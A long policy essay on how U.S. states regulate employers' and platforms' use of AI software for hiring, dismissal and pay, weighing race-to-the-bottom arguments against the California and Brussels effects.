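# When states regulate workplace and platform AI differently: do firms move to the laxest state, or do strict rules spread?

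## How states came to set different rules for the same workplace software

Most U.S. law aimed specifically at workplace AI is state law. Congress has passed no general statute on the software that employers use to hire, schedule, pay, discipline and dismiss people. Several states and New York City have written their own rules, which differ in whom they protect and what they require. A large employer usually runs the same software everywhere it operates, so it must decide how to handle the differences.

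A firm might arrange its business so that a more permissive state's law governs it, which lawyers call jurisdictional arbitrage. If states then try to attract or keep such firms by weakening rules they would otherwise want, the result is a race to the bottom. Strict rules can also spread if firms apply a large, strict state's rule everywhere or other legislatures adopt it. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's standards for car emissions. Canada, Australia and India also divide power over work between national and regional governments, so the same question can come up there.

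### What the software does

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially influences a decision about a person. The vendor is the company that builds or sells it, and the deployer is the employer or platform that uses it.

Most of these systems collect data about a worker or applicant, then use a model to turn the data into a score, ranking or recommendation. In some workplaces a manager considers the result before acting on it, while in others the software applies a cutoff automatically and no person reviews the result. Much of the legal argument is about how employers act on the results.

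*SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis for California legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sorts workplace software by function. Some products rank people. Harver scores job candidates on behavioral and personality assessments and lets the employer set a threshold, while WorkTime monitors office computers and puts productivity scores on a leaderboard. Some use patterns in other workers' data to predict who will perform well, tolerate stress or join a union. Others direct workers, such as Amadeus HoTSOS, which sends hotel housekeepers their next task and reorders the list as guests check in.

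Ride-hailing and delivery platforms rely on such software more than most employers do, because it does nearly all the managing of drivers. It offers them jobs, sets the pay for each job, tracks ratings and can close a driver's account, which the industry calls deactivation.

The committee's staff also collected examples of failures. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. A journalist testing a hiring tool got consistently high scores while reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. It is harder to say how many workers such systems affect. The bill's supporters cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. This is a rough indication at best, because it comes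 from a commercial poll cited in an advocacy letter.

### Why one tool meets many laws

Vendors sell workplace software nationally. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, has more than 11,500 clients, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Each client may hire in dozens of states, and each state chooses which facts bring a decision under its law. These facts, called connecting factors, may include where the worker lives, where the job is, where the vendor builds the tool or which state chartered the company.

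Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives employers doing business in the state duties to job applicants who live there and to anyone they evaluate for an opportunity there. A Texas retailer with a Denver store that considers a Colorado resident for a remote job must therefore take both Colorado and Texas law into account. If its vendor designs the tool in California, California law may matter too. In June 2026, a federal judge let a claim of that kind proceed against Workday.

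The main federal discrimination statutes, which cover race, sex, age and disability among other things, set minimum protections in every state, and states can add different rules of their own. Congress could preempt, or override, those additional rules, but it has not done so for employers' use of AI.

States and cities regulated workplace AI at different times and with different legal tools. New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Colorado followed in May 2024 with the first comprehensive state AI act, but legislators replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

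California now has three sets of rules. The first applies existing discrimination law to automated decisions, as the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) explains. The second set comes from the state's privacy regulator and has a compliance date of January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The employment law firm Littler says it covers only businesses with revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data. The third is the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) contains the enacted text.

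Much of the variety arose because each state attached the new problem to a statute and an agency it already had. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, so its rule is about discrimination and its human rights department is in charge. Colorado wrote its rule into consumer protection law, so a job applicant there counts as a "consumer" and the attorney general enforces the act. California's SB 947 is in the Labor Code, under the Labor Commissioner.

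The main rules as of early October 2026:

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Start date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California civil-rights regulations | Employers, toward applicants and employees | Avoid systems that discriminate on protected characteristics; keep automated-decision data four years | Civil Rights Department | October 1, 2025 | California Civil Rights Council |
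| California privacy rules | Larger businesses, toward California residents, contractors included | Notice before use; access and opt-out rights, with exceptions | California Privacy Protection Agency | January 1, 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency; Littler |
| California SB 947 | Private and public employers, toward employees | No discipline or dismissal by software alone; human corroboration and written notice if software is the primary basis | Labor Commissioner; public prosecutors | July 1, 2027 | GovBuddy |
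| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers and vendors doing business in the state, toward employees and applicants | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome; human review on request where commercially reasonable | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 | Colorado General Assembly |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers in the state | Report whether AI contributed to a mass layoff; later, tell applicants and employees about the tools | Attorney general | October 1, 2026 (layoffs); October 1, 2027 (notices) | Epstein Becker Green |
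| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers, toward applicants and employees | No discriminatory use; notice when AI is used in a covered decision | Department of Human Rights | January 1, 2026 | Epstein Becker Green |
| Texas TRAIGA | Employers in the state | No use with intent to discriminate | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 | Epstein Becker Green |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies filling jobs in the city | Yearly independent bias audit with a published summary; notice to candidates | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforcement from July 5, 2023 | City law and rules |

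Some of these rules are still changing. Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on what the explanations must contain. Illinois proposed detailed rules for its notices in May 2026 and withdrew them in June, so employers there must give a notice without settled rules on what it must contain. Until the end of 2027, Connecticut's attorney general must give employers a chance to fix violations.

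Which state is strictest depends on what the software is used for. California is the strictest on dismissal. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found no other state that bans relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. But California's SB 947 does not require notice to job applicants, while Illinois and New York City do. Colorado's act leaves out routine scheduling, and Connecticut's notice rules leave out scheduling and productivity monitoring, whereas California's privacy rules cover the assignment of work.

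The gaps are even wider for platforms, most of which classify their drivers as independent contractors. SB 947 protects employees, and Colorado's employment provisions concern work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Of the state rules in the table, only California's privacy rules expressly cover independent contractors.

State laws differ in which uses of a tool they cover, as well as in what they require. Suppose a recruiter reads a résumé scorer's ranked list before deciding whom to interview. Colorado's act covers the scorer if the ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's privacy rules cover it only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business stays outside those rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other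 relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If the recruiter meets these conditions, California's privacy rules don't apply, but Colorado's act may well still apply. Illinois requires the employer to notify the applicant whether or not the recruiter meets them. A Texas employer violates TRAIGA only if it meant to discriminate. Disparate impact (when a practice harms one group more than others, whatever the motive) is not enough under that law, though it can be under federal law.

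The penalties in these laws are modest. Colorado's run up to $20,000 per violation, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami note, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give firms 60 days to fix the problem first. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages and attorney's fees. Neither law gives workers a new right to sue. Relocating an office may cost a firm more than these penalties, which would give it little reason to move.

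### What a firm can do about a rule

A firm that dislikes a state's rule can move the regulated function to another state, which is what people usually mean when they say that regulation drives business away. If firms did this, jobs, vacancies or establishments would fall in the strict state after the rule took effect and rise in a more permissive one, with no similar shift among firms that the rule does not cover. To escape the rule, a firm has to move the jobs that trigger it. If the law applies according to where employees work, a firm with employees in Los Angeles would still be covered after moving its personnel department to Texas. California already requires employers to give advance notice of covered relocations and mass layoffs, so large moves are documented, but a relocation notice does not prove that an AI rule prompted the move.

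Reincorporation, which changes the state where a company is legally chartered, is much cheaper than moving operations and need not involve relocating any staff or offices. It appears in state corporate registries and, for listed companies, in securities filings, but it does not change payroll by state. News reports that a company "moved to Texas" can refer to either a reincorporation or a relocation of operations, so a count of such reports is poor evidence of where the work went.

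Geographic exclusion means refusing to serve or hire people in the strict state. For example, an employer might advertise a remote job but turn away Californians, or a platform might switch off a feature for drivers in Colorado. Exclusion differs from a move because the job or feature remains available to people elsewhere. It can show up in the wording of job advertisements and in differences in an app's availability between states.

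A firm that stays can follow the rule only where it applies (split compliance) or follow it everywhere (uniform compliance). The clearest test compares two workers at the same firm. Suppose that, after July 2027, an employer dismisses one person in California and one in Nevada, both mainly because of a software score. If only the California worker gets a written notice and a human check, the firm has split its process. If both workers get them, the firm has probably adopted California's rule in Nevada too, provided that the practice began around the same time as the rule. If the firm's managers had always reviewed dismissals, their review of the Nevada case doesn't show that the rule spread.

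Firms may also change a process so that the rule no longer covers it, for example by giving a recruiter real authority over the software's ranking, or they may drop the tool. The same geographical test can classify these responses by whether the firm makes the change in one state or in all of them. Noncompliance is harder to identify, because a missing notice may mean that a firm ignored the law, stopped using the tool, or decided that the law did not cover it. This problem has affected studies of compliance in New York City.

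Finally, a firm can fight the rule through lobbying, litigation or a ballot measure. These efforts show up in lobbying registrations, court dockets and campaign finance reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Uber and Lyft as registered opponents of SB 947, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's original act. A firm can oppose a bill, comply with it once it becomes law and still keep a plan to relocate.

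### Leaving a state and weakening its rule

People often confuse the claim that firms left a state with the claim that its rule got weaker. To show that firms left, researchers need to compare jobs, vacancies and establishments with what would have happened without the rule. Whether the rule got weaker can be checked by comparing successive versions of the bill or statute, but showing that business caused the change also requires some record of who asked for what and why legislators agreed.

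In June 2026, California's SB 947 still covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that "worker" was later changed to "employee" and "deactivation" was removed, though the word remains once in the enacted section on the burden of proof. An earlier amendment had already removed workers' right to sue. These changes narrowed the rule in a way that suits the platforms that opposed it. Their opposition makes influence plausible, but the amendments don't show who requested them, and they aren't evidence that any company moved a job out of California.

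A weaker rule also does not prove a race to the bottom, in which a state yields to attract or keep mobile business. Legislators and governors have other reasons to narrow a bill. When Newsom vetoed SB 947's predecessor in October 2025, he objected in his message to unfocused notice requirements and overly broad restrictions, including one on the use of customer ratings. He did not mention firms leaving. He may still have had departures in mind, but showing that would take other evidence, such as relocation threats in lobbying letters or legislators' accounts of why they changed their votes.

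Flat employment figures do not prove that competition between states had no effect. If a company threatens to leave and the legislature softens the bill in response, the company stays and payroll data show no change, even though the threat weakened the law. Firms can also leave without the state changing its rule, and then the loss appears only in the payroll data.

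## The case that competition for business will weaken state AI rules

People who expect a race to the bottom in state AI rules argue that even legislators who want a rule might give it up for fear of losing business to a neighboring state that has none.

The classic American version of this argument comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's 1933 dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, a Supreme Court case about chain stores. Florida charged retailers a license fee that rose with the number of stores they owned, and the Court struck it down. Brandeis defended the fee by recounting how states had lost control of big companies. States had once limited how much capital a company could have and what business it could do. New York, for example, capped capital at $2 million until 1881. Brandeis wrote that the states then entered a race "not of diligence but of laxity." In his view, the leading industrial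 states dropped their limits because companies could simply get charters from smaller states eager for the revenue, not because the leading states had come to think the limits undesirable.

Brandeis's main example was New York. It loosened its corporation law in 1890, after companies had begun taking charters in New Jersey, and loosened it again in 1892. That year the governor also approved a special charter for General Electric because, according to his statement quoted in a footnote to the full opinion on FindLaw, the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey. General Electric got the charter and has stayed incorporated in New York. Scholars have argued about whether competition for charters is harmful since the law professor William Cary attacked Delaware's role in 1974, but the mechanism Brandeis described doesn't depend on charters.

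### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that firms can move, or can at least open their next office elsewhere. The National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws, a federal body that reviewed the states' insurance schemes for injured workers, explained in *The Future of Workmen's Compensation* (1972) that employers tend to locate where they expect the most profit. A state that makes them pay for the by-products of industry, such as accidents, may therefore lose some employers or deter new ones.

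This competition also depends on states valuing the business, which they clearly do because it brings jobs and tax revenue. At the time of the commission, some states advertised their low compensation costs to employers.

The people who most need protection may also have less political influence than the businesses being regulated. The commission found that about 15% of employees had no coverage, and that these were usually the people who most needed it, non-union, low-wage workers such as farm hands and domestic servants. In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996), the legal scholar Peter Swire gives the influence of interest groups as one reason why states provide too little environmental law. Hiring software could involve the same imbalance. An applicant may never learn that a program rejected her, and if the job was remote, she may vote in a different state, while the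 employer knows what compliance costs and can hire a lobbyist.

Finally, states cannot bind one another, so California cannot stop Texas from offering lighter rules. States can sign compacts, but they have to persuade the state that gains most from staying out to join. The 1972 commission wanted Congress to impose its essential recommendations if states had not adopted them by July 1975. Three of its members, two of them from labor organizations, wanted Congress to set standards immediately, according to the Social Security Administration's summary.

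### A two-state game

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two states each choose a strict or a lax rule. A strict rule gives a state protection worth 4. If only one state is lax, it takes business worth 5 from the other. In each cell below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

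| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A is lax** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A strict state gets −1 when the other is lax because it keeps its protection (4) but loses the business (5). If State B is strict, State A gets 4 by being strict and 5 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets −1 by being strict and 0 by being lax. Being lax is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both states choose to be lax and get 0, when they could each have had 4 by being strict. A promise to stay strict wouldn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

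Then reduce the business at stake from 5 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is lax** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A now gets 4 by being strict and 3 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 0 by being lax. A does better by being strict whatever B does, and both states keep their rules without an agreement or help from Congress.

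The two games differ only in how much business moves. In this setup, laxity dominates when the business a lone lax state can take is worth more than the protection, and strictness dominates when it is worth less. Only business that would move because of the rule counts, and this may be a small part of what the regulated firms bring to the state. If those firms are worth 20, the first game assumes that a quarter of that value would leave, and the second assumes 15%. A dispute about whether states will race to the bottom is therefore largely about how much business would move, and showing that firms like lax rules isn't enough to settle it.

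A smaller threat of departure is enough to start the race if legislators give protection less weight than residents do. Suppose the business at stake is only 3, but legislators count the protection as worth 2 because the people who benefit rarely vote or lobby. Lax rules are once more each state's better choice, whatever other states do, even though residents of each state lose protection worth 4 to them. The first table shows that the race can also happen when legislators value protection as much as residents do.

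Unlike the players in this game, real legislatures can choose something between strict and lax, and they set rules repeatedly, so a state that loses business can retaliate later. Repetition sometimes sustains cooperation that would collapse in a single round, though this is harder among fifty states than between two.

### Why AI might make the number larger

A company that screens résumés with software can leave a strict state more easily than a steel company, which would have to leave a mill behind. The software can run in a data center in any state, and the company's engineers may already work from home. An employer using the software can also have its recruiters anywhere and, if the job is remote, hire in a state with lighter rules. In 2026, Danny Tobey, who chairs the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, and a co-author compared heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells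 somewhere else. Tobey's firm advises businesses, so the comparison is better read as a clear statement of the industry's argument than as evidence for it.

An employer can easily move its software to another state, but to avoid a rule that follows the worker, it has to move the job, and only some jobs can move. A company can hire remote customer-service staff in another state, but a Los Angeles hotel needs its cleaners in Los Angeles. AI may therefore greatly increase the amount of business a state could lose in office work, but hardly increase it in hotels, hospitals, warehouses and taxis, where employers also use software to manage people.

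*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models these choices as a sequence of steps by governments and technology companies. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, evade or, if the rules are onerous enough and evasion is too costly, exit the market. Companies evade by moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one. The government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct elsewhere.

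A company can evade a strict rule by doing the regulated work elsewhere, as Google did with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense to copyright claims, and offered the service in Europe too. European copyright liability did not extend to scanning done in America. Governments can respond by extending the reach of their laws. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which lets American authorities demand such data from U.S. companies wherever they keep it.

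Evasion is easy for digital services and hard for a business with large physical assets, which a government can seize. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to extend their laws in response. This weakens the argument that there will be a race to the bottom because software is easy to move.

The fuller version of the model adds a fourth option, capturing the regulators. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with the place it moves to. Ireland offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation, and they brought well-paid jobs and exports. This gave Ireland more reason to keep its rules light, while much of the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives. In a shorter account of the work, Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies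 captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

The model is about countries, and only part of it applies to states. The order of moves and the point about physical assets still hold, and an American state can become attached to an industry just as Ireland did. Moving between states is also easier than moving between countries because there are no customs, visas or new currency, so more business could be at stake. But "evasion" describes vendors better than employers, because a vendor can build its tool in Texas and still sell it in California, while an employer usually has to move the job itself.

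The forecast by Lancieri and colleagues applies less well to states. They mention a race to the bottom as a risk, but they expect national AI rules to stay fragmented, with occasional cooperation, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of sovereignty and national security. Those concerns have little bearing on whether Illinois makes employers tell applicants that software is scoring their résumés. Congress can also impose a common rule on all the states, and countries have no equivalent.

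### Threats that work without a departure

Legislators have to vote on AI rules before they know which firms would leave. Their decision therefore depends on how much business they think the state could lose, and firms have a strong incentive to exaggerate that loss.

The National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws thought this had happened with insurance for injured workers. It calculated that costs for the average employer rarely differed between states by more than 1% of payroll. Wages and access to markets mattered far more, and federal tax on profits would take back part of any saving from a move. The commission concluded that no rational employer would relocate for so little. Yet whenever a legislature considered better benefits, some employers were likely to warn of an exodus, and legislators had almost no way to check the claim. The commission thought it likely that the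 "specter of the vanishing employer" had dissuaded many states from reform. In the terms of the game, so little business was at stake that strict rules were a state's best choice whatever other states did, but legislators voted as if more were at stake.

This is the best historical support for the idea that threats to leave can weaken protection even when nobody moves. But it rests on the commission's judgment about why legislators acted as they did, and the commission gave other reasons too. Few legislators understood the subject or took much interest in it, and in some states employers and unions could each block a bill. Fear of losing employers seems to have slowed reform in many states, but the states had not converged on the weakest law. Nine of the fifty met at least 13 of the 16 standards that the U.S. Department of Labor recommended, while ten met four or fewer. In 1971 legislatures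 made more than 300 changes to their laws, about 50% more than usual for an odd-numbered year, though some observers attributed this to the creation of the commission itself.

AI could make such threats more believable, since a software company with remote staff can more plausibly say it will leave than a hospital can. Possible recent examples include ride-hailing platforms' threats to pull out of places that tightened their rules, and Colorado's decision to replace its AI act before the act took effect. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies used talk of an innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing a 2024 bill on the development of AI models. That bill concerned the models, not their use at work, and the veto may have had other causes.

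Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern among nations. Officials and AI companies warn that regulation will let a rival take the lead, and each country then drops safeguards that all would be better off keeping. Abiri thinks this fear persists because it helps companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He also disputes its premise, arguing that investment tends to go to regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. If that were true of states, a lax state would take little business from a strict one and might even lose some. But his argument is about national security and the most advanced AI systems, so it doesn't show how a payroll company would respond to a notice rule in Colorado.

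### What environmental enforcement shows

The main objection to this argument is empirical. States have been able to compete over pollution for decades. *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, by Saleska and Engel, explains that fear of this competition was a central reason for giving federal authorities the main responsibility for the environment. States do much of the enforcing under several of the resulting federal laws, so a state that wants to please industry can inspect and punish less without changing the law. Researchers can measure whether states do this.

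The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts a lopsided pattern. If Ohio enforces more strictly than the states it competes with for investment, it should ease off when they do, but if it is already the laxest, it should be under no pressure to tighten when they become stricter. The political scientist David Konisky (2007) tested this prediction on state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. He found clear evidence that states responded to their competitors, but not in the way the theory predicts. In his dissertation, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), he reported that some states weakened their efforts under competition while others strengthened them.

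For years there was good reason to doubt that competition for business would weaken state rules, although the evidence was mixed. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules in response to competitors when their own enforcement was stricter, as expected in a race to the bottom. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* (Konisky 2008), a survey of state environmental managers, found that regulators were sensitive to the effects of their decisions on industry.

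In a more recent joint paper, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of surface-mining and air-pollution rules. This time they found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern, which supports the pessimists' view. For mining, the pattern was stronger during Republican presidencies. For air pollution, the newer result deserves more weight than Konisky's earlier one because it covers a much longer period. His earlier finding still stands for water and hazardous waste, which the newer paper doesn't cover.

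Competition can affect statutes too. Many states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate emissions more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) found that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws.

These studies show how states behaved, but none shows that companies actually moved. The mining results are striking because coal deposits can't move, so a mining company can only choose where to dig next. If states compete even over mining, they may well compete over software firms, regardless of how many would actually leave.

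The studies also suggest watching enforcement budgets, such as Colorado's small budget for enforcing its AI act. A state that wanted to reassure employers could keep a strict AI law but assign no staff time to enforcing it, and comparing statutes would not reveal the change.

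## The case that the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone

Under the rival forecast, firms also dislike strict rules, but they comply because a big state is worth staying in. Once a firm has built a compliant product or process for that state, using it everywhere may cost less than running a second one for the rest of the country.

The political scientist David Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, based this argument on car emissions rules, where California had led since the early 1970s. A carmaker that wanted to sell in California had to meet the state's standard. Building every car to that standard let the company use one design and one production line, so drivers in Nevada could end up with cleaner cars than their own legislature required.

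The evidence that strict rules spread is stronger for cars than for regulation more broadly. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* looked at developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission rules, and found a pattern consistent with standards rising to match. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) compared what businesses in each state spent on pollution control from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California" (*Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*). California's lead on cars did not make it the leader on pollution generally, so we can't assume it will lead on workplace software.

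### How practice can turn into law

Lawyers say a rule spreads de facto when firms adopt it in their own practice, and de jure when other legislatures enact it. The law professor Anu Bradford applied Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), and her *Exporting Standards* (2014) explains how de facto spread can cause de jure spread.

If a national retailer gives every applicant the notice that Illinois requires, it bears a cost in Ohio that a local chain avoids. The retailer can remove that disadvantage by persuading Ohio's legislature to adopt the Illinois rule, and legislators can agree more easily because the state's larger employers already comply.

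Bradford thinks this second step often fails to happen. Many firms then follow the strict rule while other governments keep their laxer laws. The retailer could also remove its disadvantage against the local chain by asking Congress for a weak national rule that overrides the Illinois one. It has reason to lobby for the strict rule only if it expects that rule to last.

Legislatures can also copy a rule without any prompting from firms, because somebody else has already done the drafting. Fourteen other states have joined California's clean-car program, according to Resources' *Can State-Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles?*

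### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford sets five conditions for one jurisdiction's rule to govern business elsewhere. She wrote them for countries and mostly for products, so this section tests them on three kinds of workplace software: a résumé scorer that a vendor sells nationwide, the dismissal software that California's SB 947 regulates, and an algorithm that sets a delivery courier's pay for each job.

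A strict state's rule spreads only if firms find the state too valuable to abandon, which depends on its share of each firm's business. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean makers adjusted. California has more than a tenth of the country's people, so a national vendor or delivery platform could hardly abandon it, but an employer with five Californians on a staff of 5,000 might.

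A government needs **regulatory capacity**, meaning the expertise, staff and penalties to make firms comply. American states look weakest here. SB 947's penalties are small and Colorado set aside little money for enforcement, whereas EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover. Some breaches are also harder to detect. A dismissed worker knows she lost her job and can complain, but a courier can't see how the platform priced someone else's delivery.

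For its rule to spread, a jurisdiction must be willing to adopt the strictest one. California has done so for dismissal, but no state is strictest on every aspect of hiring. Bradford points out that a firm that can't separate its markets may have to combine the toughest parts of several laws, and so meet a higher standard than any single government requires. An employer with one national hiring process might give the notice Illinois requires, commission the audit New York City requires and offer everyone the human review Colorado requires. There is much less regulation of courier pay to spread, because most state AI rules exclude independent contractors.

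**Inelastic targets** are things that can't move away from the rule. Consumers stay where they are, while a company can incorporate elsewhere and a shipowner can register a ship under another flag. Some jobs can move and others can't. The courier's work is inelastic, but an employer could avoid both the hiring rule and the dismissal rule by filling a remote job in another state.

The fifth condition is **non-divisibility**, which means that a firm finds it impossible or too expensive to keep different standards in different places. The first four conditions only make the rule effective at home, while this one leads firms to follow it abroad. Sometimes the cause is legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell and the companies couldn't merge in America alone. It can be technical, as when Google had trouble isolating its European data. Often it is economies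 of scale, which led Dow to make all its chemicals to the EU standard.

The three workplace cases differ on this last condition. A résumé scorer is hard to divide if the rule affects how the vendor trains it. An employer can easily divide a dismissal procedure because it knows where each employee works. The pay algorithm is even easier to divide, since platforms already pay different rates in different cities.

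Bradford herself classes labor markets as divisible. A multinational can easily offer different hours, vacations and pensions in each country, and European labor law hasn't given American workers the vacations Europeans get. Unlike a car design, which a factory reproduces by the thousand, a notice or a hearing is given to one person in one place. So a Californian duty to an individual worker should stay in California, as the state's minimum wage does.

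This objection is right for some duties. It is weaker for duties that concern the software itself, because the same program may score people in forty states. Whether a firm follows the strictest state's rule everywhere then depends on the cost of a second version.

### One version or two

Suppose an employer makes 100,000 automated screening decisions a year, 15,000 of them in the strict state, and maintaining a separate version for that state costs $250,000 a year. The employer must pay for compliance on the 15,000 decisions either way, so it only needs to compare the $250,000 with the annual cost of extending the rule to the other 85,000.

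If the rule adds $2 per decision, extending it costs $170,000, and uniform compliance saves the employer $80,000. If it adds $5, extending it costs $425,000, and the employer saves $175,000 by splitting. The break-even is the cost of separation divided by the number of decisions outside the strict state:

$250,000 ÷ 85,000 ≈ $2.94 per decision

The break-even cost depends heavily on the employer's size and on how many states adopt the rule. An employer ten times as large, with the same share of decisions in the strict state and the same $250,000 separation cost, breaks even at about 29 cents per decision. One a tenth of the size breaks even at about $29. So when a duty adds a cost to every decision, the big employers with the most reach also have the most reason to split. Employers have less reason to split when other states copy the rule. If states with another 35,000 of the original employer's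 decisions adopt it, only 50,000 remain outside it and the break-even rises to $5.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed the same choice for companies facing the EU's proposed AI Act. They separated one-time costs from costs that grow with use, and asked how early in development the two versions of a product would have to diverge, which they call forking. A rule about training data forces an early fork and leaves the company maintaining two systems, while a rule about what appears on the screen allows a late one. Tesla forked late when it cut back Autopilot in Europe by software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Such updates make it easier to offer different versions of a car in different markets than it was when Vogel wrote.

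Applied to the usual duties in workplace AI rules, this reasoning gives roughly the following.

| Duty | Cost of extending it everywhere | Cost of keeping it local | Likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and correcting the model | Low once done, unless the correction makes the tool less useful | High: two models to maintain | Uniform |
| Documentation | Close to zero if the tool is the same | A second set of records if the tools differ | Uniform |
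| Notice | Low | Low: show it by address | Either |
| Human review of every decision | High: paid time in each case | Low: send cases to reviewers by location | Split |
| Human review on request | Depends on how many people ask | Low | Usually split |

The costs in the review rows depend on how long each review takes. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, the $2 in the example pays for four minutes per decision and the $5 pays for ten. A right to review on request is much cheaper. If one applicant in twenty asks for a ten-minute review, the average cost is 25 cents per decision, far below the $2.94 break-even. But the employer can run a review queue for one state without a second version of the software. If sorting cases by address costs $10,000 a year, the break-even for that duty is only 12 cents, so offering review only in that state is still cheaper.

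An employer can therefore follow the same practice everywhere in some respects and vary it by state in others. For example, it might use one tested model everywhere but give only Californians a human check. A vendor that builds a state-by-state switch can spread the $250,000 over a hundred clients at $2,500 each, which lowers each client's break-even to about 3 cents. Laws that govern how a vendor builds its product should therefore spread further than laws that govern what an employer does with the output, except where the vendor can build the switch cheaply.

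### What ties workers in different states together

The arithmetic treats each decision as separate, but hiring decisions often aren't. Suppose Californians and Texans apply for the same remote job. If one model scores the Californians and another scores the Texans, the employer can't rank them all on one list without first making the scores comparable. Bradford describes a similar problem with genetically modified crops. American farmers could in principle grow approved varieties for Europe and others for the US, but they would have to keep the two apart during pollination, harvesting, storage and shipping, so some grew only what Europe allowed. The problem matters little for a hotel hiring housekeepers, because most of the applicants live nearby.

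Complying with one state's rule can also reveal problems that matter in other states. A bias test done for one state may show that a tool rejects too many older applicants, and the employer then knows about the problem in every other state where it uses the tool and federal discrimination law applies. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that problems found under European rules might push companies to fix their products elsewhere for similar reasons. They also noted that a company might respond by keeping its products separate, so that a fault in one would not be evidence of a fault in the other.

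Firms may also apply the strictest rule everywhere to avoid embarrassment. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that some firms can't risk signalling that they take less care of consumers outside Europe. This pressure is strongest when outsiders can see the difference. Job applicants rarely compare notices across state lines, though a union with members in several states might. In June 2026, a federal judge let a claim proceed on the argument that California law can follow a vendor's product into other states. If that argument succeeds, firms may not be able to safely apply different rules based on where people live.

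None of this helps delivery couriers much, because a platform can raise pay in one city without raising it in the next, and any raise adds to its costs on every job.

### What became of the European forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively expected parts of it to change products outside Europe, especially large American companies' "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, firing and allocating tasks. They thought requirements for documentation, risk management and accuracy would spread easily beyond Europe. A requirement to train on local data would limit this spread, because companies would need a separate model for each place.

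Their summary lists some worker-management systems among the cases where strict rules are likely to spread, but they were unsure in the detailed discussion. Controversy over hiring software might push companies toward the stricter standard, but compliance might make the tools perform worse, and the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions. They thought strict rules were more likely to spread on international platforms such as LinkedIn, where running two versions costs more.

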